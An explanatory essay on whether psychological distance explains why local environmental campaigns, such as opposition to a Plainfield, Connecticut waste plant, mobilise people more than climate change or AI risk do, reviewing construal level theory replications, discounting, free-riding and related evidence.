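# Do distant, global risks mobilise people less? Local environmental campaigns, climate change and AI risk

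## The comparison and what it is meant to explain

Many residents often protest against plans for a dump, a power plant or an incinerator near their homes. Climate change is a far larger danger, but it seems to move fewer people to political action. A common explanation is psychological distance, meaning how far away a danger feels. On this account, residents fight an incinerator because it is close, but don't act on global emissions because those seem to affect other people, elsewhere, in the future. Researchers have therefore often advised climate campaigners to present the risk as nearer so that more people will act, and some writers now give similar advice to people who campaign about artificial intelligence.

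Plainfield, a town in eastern Connecticut, is the local case in this comparison. SMART Technology Systems wants to build a plant there that would turn about 1,800 tons of household rubbish a day into gas and use it to generate electricity. The company held a public meeting at the town hall on May 7, 2025. According to its *Public Participation Report* (2025), several hundred people came and about fifty of them spoke during the four-hour meeting. Within weeks the town held a non-binding referendum, and residents rejected the plant by 1,148 votes to 125. Government Technology's *Connecticut Residents Object to Plans for High-Tech Trash Plant* reports that homeowners feared pollution, illness, traffic and falling property values. Data centres now draw similar crowds. More than 500 people attended a hearing in Cromwell, also in Connecticut, on December 3, 2026, according to Connecticut Public's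 *Cromwell passes data center moratorium* (2026).

In August 2026, SMART asked the state for a ruling on the plant, and it withdrew the request on October 8, according to the docket for the Connecticut Siting Council's *Petition No. 1719* (2026). The timing does not show that the residents' opposition caused the withdrawal.

The global side of the comparison has to rely on national surveys, because towns seldom face climate change as a single decision. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the climate communication centres at Yale and George Mason universities, surveyed 930 registered US voters in April 2026. Two percent said they were taking part in a campaign to persuade elected officials to act on global warming, and 10% said they had contacted an official about it in the past year. In the 2025 edition, based on a survey the previous November, 19% said they had signed a petition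 about global warming within the year and 7% said they had gone to a local government meeting about it.

Compared with these figures, Plainfield looks less exceptional than its crowded town hall suggests. Only 12% of the town voted in the referendum. Two percent of registered voters nationwide is several million people, more than any local campaign could attract. People tend to overstate their civic activity when interviewed, so the national figures are probably too high. Plainfield is also a selected case, because proposals that nobody contests don't make the news. But the local campaign was clearly concentrated, with a visible part of one small town turning out within weeks against one project.

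The difference is also hard to explain by a belief that the global problem is minor. *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2012) cites cross-national research in which people in both rich and poor countries tended to rate environmental damage as more serious globally than locally. If perceived severity alone drove action, the global problem should mobilise more people than local ones.

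### Psychological distance

Psychological distance is how far a thing feels from oneself in time, place, social similarity and likelihood. *Construal Level Theory and Psychological Distancing*, by Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues, traces the idea to the field theory of the psychologist Kurt Lewin. The idea starts from the observation that people directly experience only the here and now, so everything else is at some mental distance. The table shows how climate change and AI can each be seen as distant on each of the four dimensions.

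| Dimension | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The serious flooding will come after 2080. | Humans might lose control of AI, but generations from now. |
| Place | Rising seas threaten Pacific islands, a long way from my county. | If a system goes wrong, it will be in a laboratory on another continent. |
| Social likeness | Heat kills farm labourers, and I work in an office. | AI will replace translators, and I am a nurse. |
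| Likelihood | The forecasts of severe warming may turn out wrong. | AI could in theory cause human extinction, but it is a long shot. |

The dimensions tend to vary together. Events in the remote future, for instance, also feel less certain. According to construal level theory, the main theory in the field, people also think of distant things in more abstract terms. But a danger can be near on one dimension and far on another. The Plainfield plant would be close to the objectors and affect people much like them, but it had not been built or approved by the state. Felt distance also does not always match physical distance. Wang and colleagues point out that people may care a great deal about a faraway place and not at all about strangers nearby.

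Two features of the definition make distance hard to measure. One is that seeing a risk as unlikely is hard to separate from not believing in it. In the companion report on beliefs and attitudes from spring 2026, 68% of Americans thought global warming was happening, 16% thought it was not, and 16% did not know. A person who doubts that the climate is changing will score as "distant" from climate change and will also do little about it, but doubt may explain both. Wang and colleagues report that felt distance and scepticism correlate strongly, and suggest that saying "it is far away" may sometimes be a way of expressing denial.

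The other difficulty is that closeness can be confused with caring. Some researchers, including Wang, have tried defining closeness by whether an issue affects something a person values. This covers someone devoted to coral reefs they will never see, but it also makes it nearly true by definition that people act more on issues they feel close to. A fair test of the distance explanation therefore has to measure closeness and caring separately.

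### Worry, salience, support, private behaviour and mobilisation

Discussions of how people "respond" to a risk often conflate five different outcomes. Worry is the emotional one. Americans' concern about climate change was near a record high in 2026, and only 23% of those polled did not worry about it at all, according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026).

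Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important, and climate change ranks low. In the November 2025 survey, 35% of registered voters called global warming "very important" to their vote in the coming congressional elections. Each voter then picked a single most important issue from those they had rated highest, and 1% picked global warming, which put it 17th out of 25. Protecting democracy came first with 18%, followed by the cost of living with 16%.

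Respondents can support a policy without having to act, and support is much higher. In April 2026 the share of voters in favour ranged from 65% for moving the whole economy to clean energy by 2050 to 88% for federal money to help farmers store more carbon in their soil. Private behaviour is what people do as consumers and householders, such as which car they buy or how they heat their homes. A third of the voters said they were likely to consider an electric car next time, though this is only an intention.

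Mobilisation means people taking part in collective political action, such as protests, petitions, hearings or campaign groups. The people who filled the Plainfield town hall were mobilised in this sense, and their nearest national counterpart is the 2% of voters who are in a climate campaign. A poll on climate worry measures a different outcome from attendance at a hearing, so the two are not directly comparable.

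Willingness to take part is a poor stand-in for taking part. The November 2025 survey asked about both:

| Action on global warming | Would do it if asked | Did it in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition | 54% | 19% |
| Donate money to an organisation | 32% | 13% |
| Contact government officials | 30% | 10% |
| Attend a local government meeting | 33% | 7% |

Part of the gap may exist because nobody asked them to take part, whereas the survey question supposed a request from a person they liked and respected. Either way, an experiment that raises stated willingness by a few points does not show that the same approach would get anyone to attend a meeting.

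### How to read r and d

Surveys on distance usually report a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things go together across people. An r of 0 means there is no straight-line relation between how distant climate change feels to people and how much they do about it. If distance discourages action, r between the two should be negative. By convention, researchers call an r of 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large, ignoring the sign.

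If feeling close to climate change were uncorrelated with action, half of the people who feel closer to it than the typical person would also be more active than the typical person. That share rises to about 53% with a correlation of 0.1, about 60% with 0.3 and about 67% with 0.5, assuming that both measures follow a bell curve. Even a correlation of 0.5, which is usually called "large", leaves about a third of these people less active than the typical person.

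Experiments compare groups, for example people who read about floods in their own county and people who read about floods abroad. Their results often come as d, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how much individuals ordinarily vary:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose willingness to act, on a scale from 1 to 7, averages 4.3 among people who read the local story and 4.0 among those who read the foreign one, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then d is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2, which is small by convention. The average reader of the local story would be more willing to act than about 58% of those who read the foreign one, where 50% would mean no effect. A d of 0.5 counts as medium and corresponds to 69%, and a d of 0.8 is large and corresponds to 79%. With two groups of equal size, a d of 0.2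 is equivalent to an r of about 0.1.

Small effects can matter. If 2% of people currently join campaigns, and a message increased everyone's underlying readiness to join by a d of 0.2, the share joining would rise to roughly 3%, which is about half as many campaigners again. But the message would have to change people's real readiness lastingly, not just the answer they give a minute after reading it.

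### Four claims

van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, describe the idea that distance is a major barrier to climate action as widely assumed. The assumption contains four separate claims:

1. People see far-off global risks as distant.
2. People who see them as distant do less about them.
3. Making such a risk feel closer makes people act more.
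4. Local campaigns draw more people because of distance, and not because of other differences between local and global problems.

Van Valkengoed and colleagues argue that if most people already think climate change is happening now and near them, distance cannot explain why most of them do not mobilise, even if it strongly affects the few who see it as remote. In their review of the literature, they also dispute that people who see climate change as distant necessarily do less about it, and that making it seem closer reliably leads people to do more.

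Inferring a remedy from a correlation is especially questionable. *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change* (Brügger, Dessai and colleagues, 2015) notes how often people recommend "proximising", which means stressing the consequences that are close in space and time. In the University of Nottingham's *Climate change message needs to be closer to home to hit home*, Alexa Spence, who led the 2012 paper on distance, argued that climate change is abstract and that people will be more likely to act sustainably if communicators make it more real. Yet Spence and colleagues had interviewed 1,822 people in Britain once each, in early 2010. Such a survey can show whether people who feel nearer to climate change are readier to act, but not what happens when a message makes someone feel nearer. The actions it asked about also mostly concerned sustainable living rather than joining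 a protest or attending a hearing.

Causation could also run the other way. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may see climate change as distant to avoid guilt or fear, or to fit in with their own group. For them, seeing it as distant is a result of not wanting to act, and a message about local floods may provoke resistance.

Even if nearness does make people somewhat more active, it does not follow that nearness filled the hall in Plainfield. State law obliged the company to tell the neighbours, so it wrote to every property within half a mile, put up a sign on the site, ran two notices in the local newspaper and held a meeting at a fixed hour. Residents faced one named company and one proposal. The town's Republican and Democratic committees wrote a joint letter against the plant, whereas 84% of liberal Democrats and 11% of conservative Republicans want the president and Congress to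 give global warming high priority. In April 2026, 46% of voters were at least moderately confident that people like them could affect what their local government does about global warming, compared with 37% for the federal government. Any of these differences might bring people out, and comparing Plainfield with the national surveys is not enough to separate their effects from that of distance.

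### The argument carried over to AI

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) applies much of this reasoning to catastrophic AI risk, the danger that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It argues that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because the danger is abstract and unlike anything in people's own lives. It recommends talking about jobs and children instead, themes that did better in its own message test. It also argues that people shy away from reminders of death, which would be a problem of the threat feeling too close, not too distant. People disagree about whether AI catastrophe is distant in time. The paper classes it among "long-term threats", but also refers to shortening timelines to transformative AI and cites a scenario called *AI 2027*. Someone who expects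 such systems within a few years does not see the danger as far off in time, though they may still find it unlikely or hard to picture.

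## How distance is supposed to weaken the response

If distance keeps people from acting on climate change, it must do so indirectly, for example by changing how they picture the danger, what they feel about it or how much weight they give it. Construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman began to develop in the 1990s, is about how people picture things. A "construal" is a person's mental picture of something, and its "level" is how abstract that picture is.

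### From distance to abstract thinking to choice

Imagining a distant thing in less detail can be useful, because circumstances are more likely to differ the further away it is, and a general description still applies when they do. *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a request to "play a CD", which makes sense only where people own CDs, whereas "play some music" makes sense almost anywhere and in any decade.

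According to Trope and Liberman, people think of distant things in more abstract terms, keeping the purpose and main features and dropping the details. They might think of a friend's wedding next year as a celebration of the couple's love, but on the evening before, they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. The theory predicts the same effect for things that are far away, involve people unlike themselves or are unlikely to happen.

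Abstract thinking should then affect choices, making people care more about how desirable an option is and less about how feasible it is. Soderberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which Todorov, Goren and Trope asked people how willing they were to sign up for promotional campaigns. When campaigns were unlikely to take place, people were keener on the desirable ones and less keen on the ones that were easy to join. Psychologists call such effects on judgement and behaviour "downstream" because they are supposed to follow from the change in abstraction.

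Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2019), in *Climate Change From a Distance*, explain how this could apply to climate change. People who see it as distant may have only a vague idea of it, and so find it hard to think of anything specific to do. This explanation has two steps, from distance to abstract thinking and from abstract thinking to inaction, and the evidence for each is separate.

### How psychologists measure abstraction

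The most common measure of abstract thinking is the Behavior Identification Form, a list of 25 everyday activities. For each activity, people choose the better of two descriptions. For "locking a door", the choices are "putting a key in the lock", which describes how a person does it, and "securing the house", which describes why. More "why" answers count as more abstract thinking.

Liberman and Trope used 19 of the activities in a 1998 experiment with 32 people. Those who imagined doing them next year gave more abstract answers than those who imagined doing them tomorrow (d = 0.92). In 2006 Kentaro Fujita and colleagues asked 68 students in New York to imagine a new apartment, either just under 3 miles away or near Los Angeles, more than 3,000 miles away. Students who imagined the faraway apartment gave more abstract answers (d = 0.55).

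Soderberg and colleagues later pooled 267 experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They found that distance had a medium-sized effect both on how abstractly people think and on the consequences of that abstraction. But many of the experiments were small, and small studies that find no effect often go unpublished, which makes the average effect look larger than it is.

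In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood list earlier experiments that used the form. Four experiments with 26 to 68 people each found effects of 0.54 to 0.88. The largest experiment, which was unpublished and had 897 people, found a small effect in the opposite direction. Ledgerwood had worked on the 2015 meta-analysis, and she, Sánchez and Coleman now think it probably overestimated the effect.

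Statisticians can try to correct for missing studies, but the result depends on what they assume about those studies. Soderberg and colleagues' own correction still left a positive effect, with a lower bound of 0.23. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2024 with newer methods and found far more positive results in the literature than studies of that size should produce. They estimated an effect of distance on abstraction close to zero, and only new data could settle the disagreement.

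### The 2026 replication

*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested 11,775 people, with an average age of about 22, in 78 laboratories across 27 countries and regions. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected any data. This makes it harder to hide a disappointing result or to keep changing the analysis until it produces a finding.

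The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four experiments, one for each dimension of distance, and then to a near or a distant version. For time and place, they repeated the 1998 and 2006 experiments as closely as they could. They found no suitable experiment to repeat for social distance or likelihood, so they adapted the same design. A positive d in the table means people gave more abstract answers in the distant version, which is what the theory predicts.

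| Distance | Near version | Distant version | Original d | New d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing the activities tomorrow | Doing them next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Place | A new home just outside one's own city | A new home outside a faraway city in the same country | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social likeness | Activities of a person much like oneself | Activities of a person of another age, gender and background | None | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
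| Likelihood | A friend who has a 95% chance of moving house and will need help | The same friend with a 5% chance | None | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

Only distance in time had an effect that was in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero, and it was tiny. People who imagined next year gave an average of 9.41 abstract answers out of 19, compared with 9.09 for those who imagined tomorrow. In the replication, the average person in the distant group answered more abstractly than about 53% of the near group, compared with about 82% in the 1998 experiment. Answers shifted clearly in the predicted direction for five of the 19 activities and clearly in the opposite direction for another five.

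An experiment would need almost 5,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one for distance in time. The typical earlier experiment on distance and abstraction had 70.

The result for likelihood is consistent with two earlier failed replications by Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020), which tested published effects of likelihood with 115 and 120 people. The original studies had 20 and 34.

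### Why the social result disappeared

The social experiment seemed to contradict the theory, because people described the activities of someone *like* themselves more abstractly. But the form's abstract answers also tend to sound nicer than its concrete ones. For "taking a test", for example, the abstract answer is "showing one's knowledge" and the concrete one is "answering questions". In a separate test, people rated the abstract answers as clearly more positive, with a d of about 0.7. Participants seem to have chosen the abstract answers for the person who resembled them because those answers were more flattering.

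A reviewer had raised this possibility before data collection began. Calderon and colleagues checked it against data from an older experiment, saw little sign of a problem and went ahead. Afterwards they used the ratings to estimate what people would have chosen if both answers had sounded equally positive. This reduced the social effect to almost zero (d = 0.006). The same adjustment raised the effect of time slightly, to 0.12, and barely changed the results for place and likelihood. The social experiment therefore neither supports the theory nor counts against it.

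### Objections to the replication

Defenders of the theory responded in the same journal. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* argues that the replication fell short of normal standards. According to the paper, many participants were inattentive, some were not native speakers of the language of the study, and some translations changed the meaning of the materials. It also calls the manipulations of distance confusing, weak or mixed up with how positive things sounded. It reports a reanalysis of some of the replication data and a new experiment, and both show an effect of time on abstraction.

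Calderon's team does not seem to have published a reply by early December 2026, but the original paper has evidence on several of these points. About 17% of participants could not correctly recall the scenario they had been given. Excluding them left the effect of time at 0.08, although the interval then just included zero, and hardly changed the other results. However, one recall question cannot catch everyone who was inattentive. If bad translations had hidden a sizeable effect, the effects would probably have differed between countries or languages, but they did not detectably differ.

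The complaint about weak manipulations is harder to assess. People rated the distant versions as much more distant than the near ones (d between 0.98 and 1.98). But each person rated a slightly reworded scenario from an experiment they had not taken part in, so that the ratings would not influence the main answers. According to the commentary, this did not check the actual manipulations. A person can agree that next year is further away than tomorrow without having imagined either one vividly.

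The experiment by Sánchez and colleagues suggests that this matters somewhat. They had 485 Californian students pick out the date one day or one year ahead and then spend a minute imagining their life on that day, and they excluded those who chose the wrong date. The students who imagined the following year gave more abstract answers, with a d of 0.28 and an interval from 0.10 to 0.46. That is several times the multi-lab estimate but less than a third of the 1998 result, and the two intervals overlap. Time probably has a small effect on abstraction when people pay attention, but there is much less reason to think that place and likelihood do.

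Another possible explanation is the form itself. It can detect abstract thinking, since scores differed by a d of 1.42 when the researchers directly told people to think in abstract or concrete terms. Of the five measures they tested on a computer, it was the only one that worked as intended. But it covers only the difference between "why" and "how", while abstraction in the theory also includes, for instance, sorting things into broader categories. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, another commentary on the replication, also raises concerns about design and measurement, and recommends using the results to revise the theory rather than declaring it a success or a failure.

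The problem seems to extend beyond a few experiments. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference paper at the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, describes a project that repeated 20 randomly selected studies of the theory with 6,513 people in total. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average effect was below r = 0.1.

Wang and colleagues tested this more directly for climate change. They surveyed two groups of just over 200 Australians and ran an experiment with 319 people, measuring how distant climate change felt to people and how abstractly they were thinking. The two were unrelated in all three studies.

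### Why closeness would not necessarily raise action

Even if the theory is right and distance does make people think more abstractly, bringing climate change closer would not necessarily make them do more about it. Wang and colleagues point out that abstract thinking can direct attention to long-term goals and core beliefs and strengthen self-control, all of which may favour protecting the climate. Concrete thinking can help too, because people are more likely to follow through on a specific plan. The theory alone does not predict which effect is larger.

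In *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, Brügger and colleagues argue that the theory predicts distance will change what people base their decisions on, but does not predict that distance itself will make them more or less willing to act. They ran two experiments in which some people focused on climate change as something near and others as something distant. When judging the risk and deciding what to support, people with the distant focus relied more on their scepticism, while those with the near focus relied more on their fear.

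A made-up example shows why average support might then not change. Suppose a person's support for climate policy is a weighted average of their fear of climate change and their acceptance that it is real, each scored from 0 to 10. When climate change seems distant, fear has a weight of 0.3 and acceptance 0.7. When it seems close, the weights are reversed. Ana is frightened but doubts that climate change is real, while Ben is convinced but calm. Making climate change seem closer would raise Ana's support and lower Ben's, and the two changes could cancel out.

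| | Fear | Acceptance | Support from a distance | Support close up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Ben | 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Average | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Making climate change feel closer gains Ana's support but loses Ben's. A campaign that did this would gain support overall only if its audience had more people like Ana than like Ben, or if the message also made people more afraid.

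The evidence for this account is incomplete. Brügger and colleagues found the expected pattern when they measured self-reported fear, but not when they tried to raise or lower fear experimentally. People who report more fear may differ from others in many ways, such as their politics or how much they already know, so the result does not show that fear itself produced the pattern. The experiments are stronger evidence against the usual advice than for a replacement.

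The theory's experiments also differ from the situation campaigners face. In the study of promotional campaigns, the thing people might sign up for was itself near or distant. With climate change, the danger may be decades away, but people are asked to sign a petition at their door or attend a hearing next week. The expense and inconvenience of taking part are concrete whether the danger is near or distant, and a message about local floods doesn't reduce them.

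### Other ways in which distance might matter

The replication by Calderon and colleagues tested only whether distance increases abstraction. It did not measure effects on behaviour, so it does not rule out an influence of distance on action, but it makes it unlikely that much of that influence comes through abstract thinking. In a simple chain, the effect through abstraction is the effect of distance on abstraction multiplied by the effect of abstraction on action. If distance in time raises abstraction by 0.08 standard deviations, then even if each standard deviation of abstraction reduced action by 0.5 standard deviations, distance would reduce action by only 0.04 standard deviations through this route. Calderon and colleagues ask how such small effects on abstraction could account for the much larger downstream effects in earlier studies, and suggest looking for explanations that do not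 need the theory.

Distance may weaken people's response through emotion. A flood that might reach a person's own street may frighten them more than one elsewhere, however abstractly they think about either. *Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction* covers many experiments on distance and feelings, and proposes that distance and abstraction affect emotions differently, depending on whether the emotion comes from a concrete or an abstract judgement. If so, distance would not weaken every feeling that could lead people to act.

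A distant danger could motivate people less even if they pictured it in perfect detail rather than abstractly. A person who puts the chance of a disaster at 5% has less reason to prepare for it than one who puts it at 50%. People may also care less about strangers than about their neighbours, and may learn differently from a flood they have lived through than from one they have read about.

### Time discounting

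Time discounting is the practice of giving a future gain or loss less weight than the same gain or loss today. People do it out of impatience, because they may not live to see the outcome, or because they expect to be richer by then. In its simplest form, the weight shrinks by a fixed percentage each year:

present value = future loss / (1 + annual rate)^years

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss of 1,000 in 50 years counts as 1,000 / 1.03^50, or about 228 today. Someone who discounts at this rate would pay at most 228 now to prevent it. Small differences in the rate have large effects over long periods, as the table shows for the same loss.

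| Annual rate | In 5 years | In 20 years | In 50 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 951 | 820 | 608 | 370 |
| 3% | 863 | 554 | 228 | 52 |
| 5% | 784 | 377 | 87 | 8 |

Unlike construal level theory, discounting clearly predicts that people have more reason to act when a loss is nearer in time. If someone who expected a loss in 50 years learns that it will come in 20, its weight rises from 23% to 55% of its full value at a discount rate of 3% a year. Discounting depends only on time, so it doesn't reduce the weight of a flood tomorrow because it is on another continent. It would also make little difference to someone who expects an AI catastrophe within five years, since that loss would keep at least 86% of its weight at the same rate.

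A distant loss can count for as much as a near one, or more, if it is large enough. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss 50 years away has to be about 4.4 times as large as one today to carry equal weight, and at 5% about 11.5 times. If climate change is hundreds of times more harmful than an incinerator, ordinary discounting cannot by itself explain why residents fight the incinerator rather than climate change. But one person going to a meeting might noticeably improve the chance of stopping the incinerator, and would have almost no effect on global warming, with or without discounting.

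## Explanations that do not depend on distance

Several possible explanations for the contrast do not rely on distance. One is that a single person's effort has a tiny effect on global warming. The table lists these explanations, each with an observation that would favour it.

| Explanation | Why fewer people act on a global problem | What would favour it over distance |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | One person's effort hardly changes the outcome, and everyone shares the benefit. | People also stay at home over nearby problems that one person cannot affect, such as city smog. |
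| No clear target | There is no single opponent and no one decision to block. | People who live far from a proposed pipeline join the campaign against it. |
| Weak networks | No group that people already belong to asks them to come. | Among people equally near a site, those in local groups turn out more. |
| Few visible wins | People rarely see a campaign succeed. | News of past victories gets people to act without making the danger seem closer. |
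| Limited attention | More urgent problems take up people's time. | Campaigns shrink during a recession, though climate change seems no further away. |
| Misjudging others | People wrongly think that few others care. | Correcting the mistake gets people to act. |

### Free-riding

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested people will not organise to pursue a common interest unless their group is quite small or something such as coercion makes them contribute. The political economist Elinor Ostrom writes that this argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains the reasoning. If too few people contribute, one more contribution will not be enough, and if enough people do, everyone else benefits without contributing. Leaving the work to others for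 this reason is called free-riding.

A household can have the same amount at stake in two campaigns but much less chance of affecting the outcome of one of them. In an invented example, a household expects to lose $20,000 if an incinerator opens nearby and another $20,000 from climate change. Writing letters and going to a few meetings could raise the chance of stopping the incinerator by 2 percentage points. The same effort in a climate campaign would raise the chance of avoiding the climate loss by one in ten million.

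value of the effort = personal loss × change in the chance of avoiding it

- Incinerator: $20,000 × 0.02 = $400
- Climate change: $20,000 × 0.0000001 = $0.002, or a fifth of a cent

If the letters and meetings cost the household $100 in time and trouble, it should join the local campaign but not the climate one. Distance doesn't explain the difference, because the two losses are the same size and could both happen this year. Bringing climate change closer would also do little to make the climate effort worthwhile. The loss would have to count 200,000 times as much for that effort to be worth $400, and at a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss 50 years nearer counts only about 4.4 times as much.

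The result is different if the household also cares about other people. Suppose the incinerator would cost 500 households $20,000 each, and climate change would cost 100 million households the same. The household's effort is then worth a total of $200,000 to everyone affected in either campaign. Even if the household gave other people's losses only a thousandth of the weight of its own, its climate effort would be worth about $200 to it, more than the effort costs. Free-riding therefore explains the contrast only if people think mainly of their own losses, or don't believe that such tiny chances are real.

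Free-riding should also affect local campaigns, because one more person adds little to an already full meeting hall. It may partly explain the low turnout in Plainfield's referendum.

If people free-ride, they should be less likely to protest when they expect a large turnout, which the distance explanation does not predict. *Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021) tested this at the Global Climate Strike of September 20, 2019, using three surveys of 1,510 adults in Germany's four largest cities. Before the strike, participants estimated on average that 25% of the people in the survey would attend the rally in their city. The researchers then used randomly assigned information to shift these estimates. In December, 11% of participants said they had gone. On average, each additional percentage point of expected turnout lowered a person's chance of attending by 0.67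 percentage points.

The participants were volunteers from a market research panel, recalling what they had done almost three months earlier, so the 11% is a poor guide to turnout in those cities. The effect of expectations is more reliable, because the information was assigned at random. But earlier experiments and studies on other protests had given mixed results, and people may free-ride on some movements and not on others.

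### Why people protest anyway

The obvious objection to Olson is that people joined the strike, which no one would have done if everyone had reasoned like the household in the example. According to Jarke-Neuert and colleagues, it reportedly drew 7.6 million people to more than 6,000 events in 185 countries.

One reply is that protesters get something that people who stay at home do not. They may enjoy belonging to a group they admire, or see themselves as the kind of person who stands up for a cause. Another is that some people feel a moral duty to go, whether or not their presence changes anything. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues' statistical model allows for both kinds of motive. A person can have a fixed reason to attend, such as duty, and still become less likely to go when they expect a crowd.

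A third reply is collective efficacy, the belief that one's group can achieve a goal by acting together. This belief alone does not answer Olson's argument, because a group that can succeed may not need any particular member. But it would matter to people who consider what the group can achieve rather than what difference they will make themselves, or who feel a duty to help only when success is possible.

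*The genesis of climate change activism* (Roser-Renouf, Maibach and colleagues, 2014) used a survey of 2,164 Americans from late 2008 to examine these motives. About 17% had contacted an official, supported an organisation or attended a meeting or rally about global warming in the past year. The researchers emphasise that 3% of people who were certain of global warming and saw it as very dangerous were active, compared with 40% of those who also believed that humans cause it and can reduce it, but the 3% represents one person in a group of 31.

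Among people in the same survey who were certain of global warming, thought it very dangerous, and believed that humans cause it and can reduce it, 40% were active. The share was 33% among those who doubted that humans could reduce it but held the other three beliefs. The difference was somewhat larger for people who saw less danger but held the other three beliefs, of whom 27% were active. The measure of risk included when the harm would begin and whom it would affect, so this last result may partly reflect distance.

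People can also believe a problem is solvable without believing activism will help solve it. Almost three-quarters of respondents thought none of the three kinds of activism would have much effect, and only 12% considered rallies effective. People who thought activism worked were more active, even after Roser-Renouf and colleagues accounted for other differences. Worry and personal importance had no direct link to activism once the model included the other factors. They seemed to matter mainly because worried people talked about the issue more, and talking about it was the strongest predictor of activism. A third of respondents gave "I am not an activist" as a reason for not taking part, which fits the idea that identity matters.

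All of this comes from one survey, so the direction of causation is uncertain. Joining a campaign may lead people to believe in activism and talk about climate change more.

### An opponent, a decision and a network

When one company makes one proposal, as in Plainfield, residents have someone to blame and a decision to block, and they eventually learn whether they have won. Billions of people emit greenhouse gases, and no single vote could stop those emissions.

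Climate campaigners can sometimes find a target of the same kind. Roser-Renouf and colleagues give the example of Keystone XL, a pipeline that would have carried Canadian oil into the United States. About 40,000 people protested against it in Washington in February 2013, and by late April the State Department had received a million comments opposing it. The route ran through the Great Plains, so most of the protesters probably did not live near it, and a single decision seems to have mobilised them even though their own homes were not at stake. However, the case does not completely separate the effect of having a target from the effect of distance, because farmers and other residents along the route also feared for their land and water.

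Neighbours often know each other already, through churches, clubs, schools or political parties, and someone they trust can ask them to take part. In Plainfield, the two party committees could reach many residents with one letter. In the 2008 survey, people who had been politically active on other issues were also more active on climate change, which is consistent with this explanation. But these networks do not have to be near the danger. More than 10,000 congregations had joined Interfaith Power and Light, a religious climate campaign, by the time Roser-Renouf and colleagues wrote. The sociologist Doug McAdam also includes organisation in his account of climate activism. A study of 20 communities facing energy projects found that living near a project often did not lead to much protest.

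Local campaigns also produce visible wins. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that more than a quarter of the fossil fuel projects that met public resistance were cancelled, suspended or delayed. Resistance may not have caused all of those outcomes, since weak projects may both attract protest and run out of money. Still, opponents of a power station can point to earlier cases where opponents got what they wanted.

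Goldwert and colleagues also tested whether hearing about success makes people more willing to act. They compared 17 messages among 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective message described successful climate campaigns, such as the Sunrise Movement's push for federal climate legislation, and told people that taking part would make them happier and more connected to others. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. The message did not rely on making climate change seem nearer, so other things can also make people more willing to act.

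The experiment combined past wins with emotional benefits, so it cannot show which of the two worked. Some outcomes were commitments people may not keep, such as attending a demonstration. Others took effort at the time, such as writing a letter that the researchers delivered to the person's representative.

### Limited attention

People who consider climate change serious may still spend their time on something more urgent. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. Studies after the 2008 recession seemed to support this, as economic trouble displaced some of the public's concern about the climate. Distance does not explain this change well, because a recession does not make the effects of climate change more distant.

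The pandemic was a much harder test. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people considered climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale (d = 0.09). Although the country was still in lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, and 33% thought the opposite.

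Attention to climate change did fall during the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Sisco and colleagues concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention rather than of worry.

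The evidence is not entirely consistent. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) covers nearly 24 million tweets about climate change from 2018 to 2022. When COVID-19 surged, these tweets expressed less fear and anxiety, though the association weakened after 2020. But the surveys are better evidence about worry, because people may change what they post without changing how they feel, and those who post about climate change are not typical of the public.

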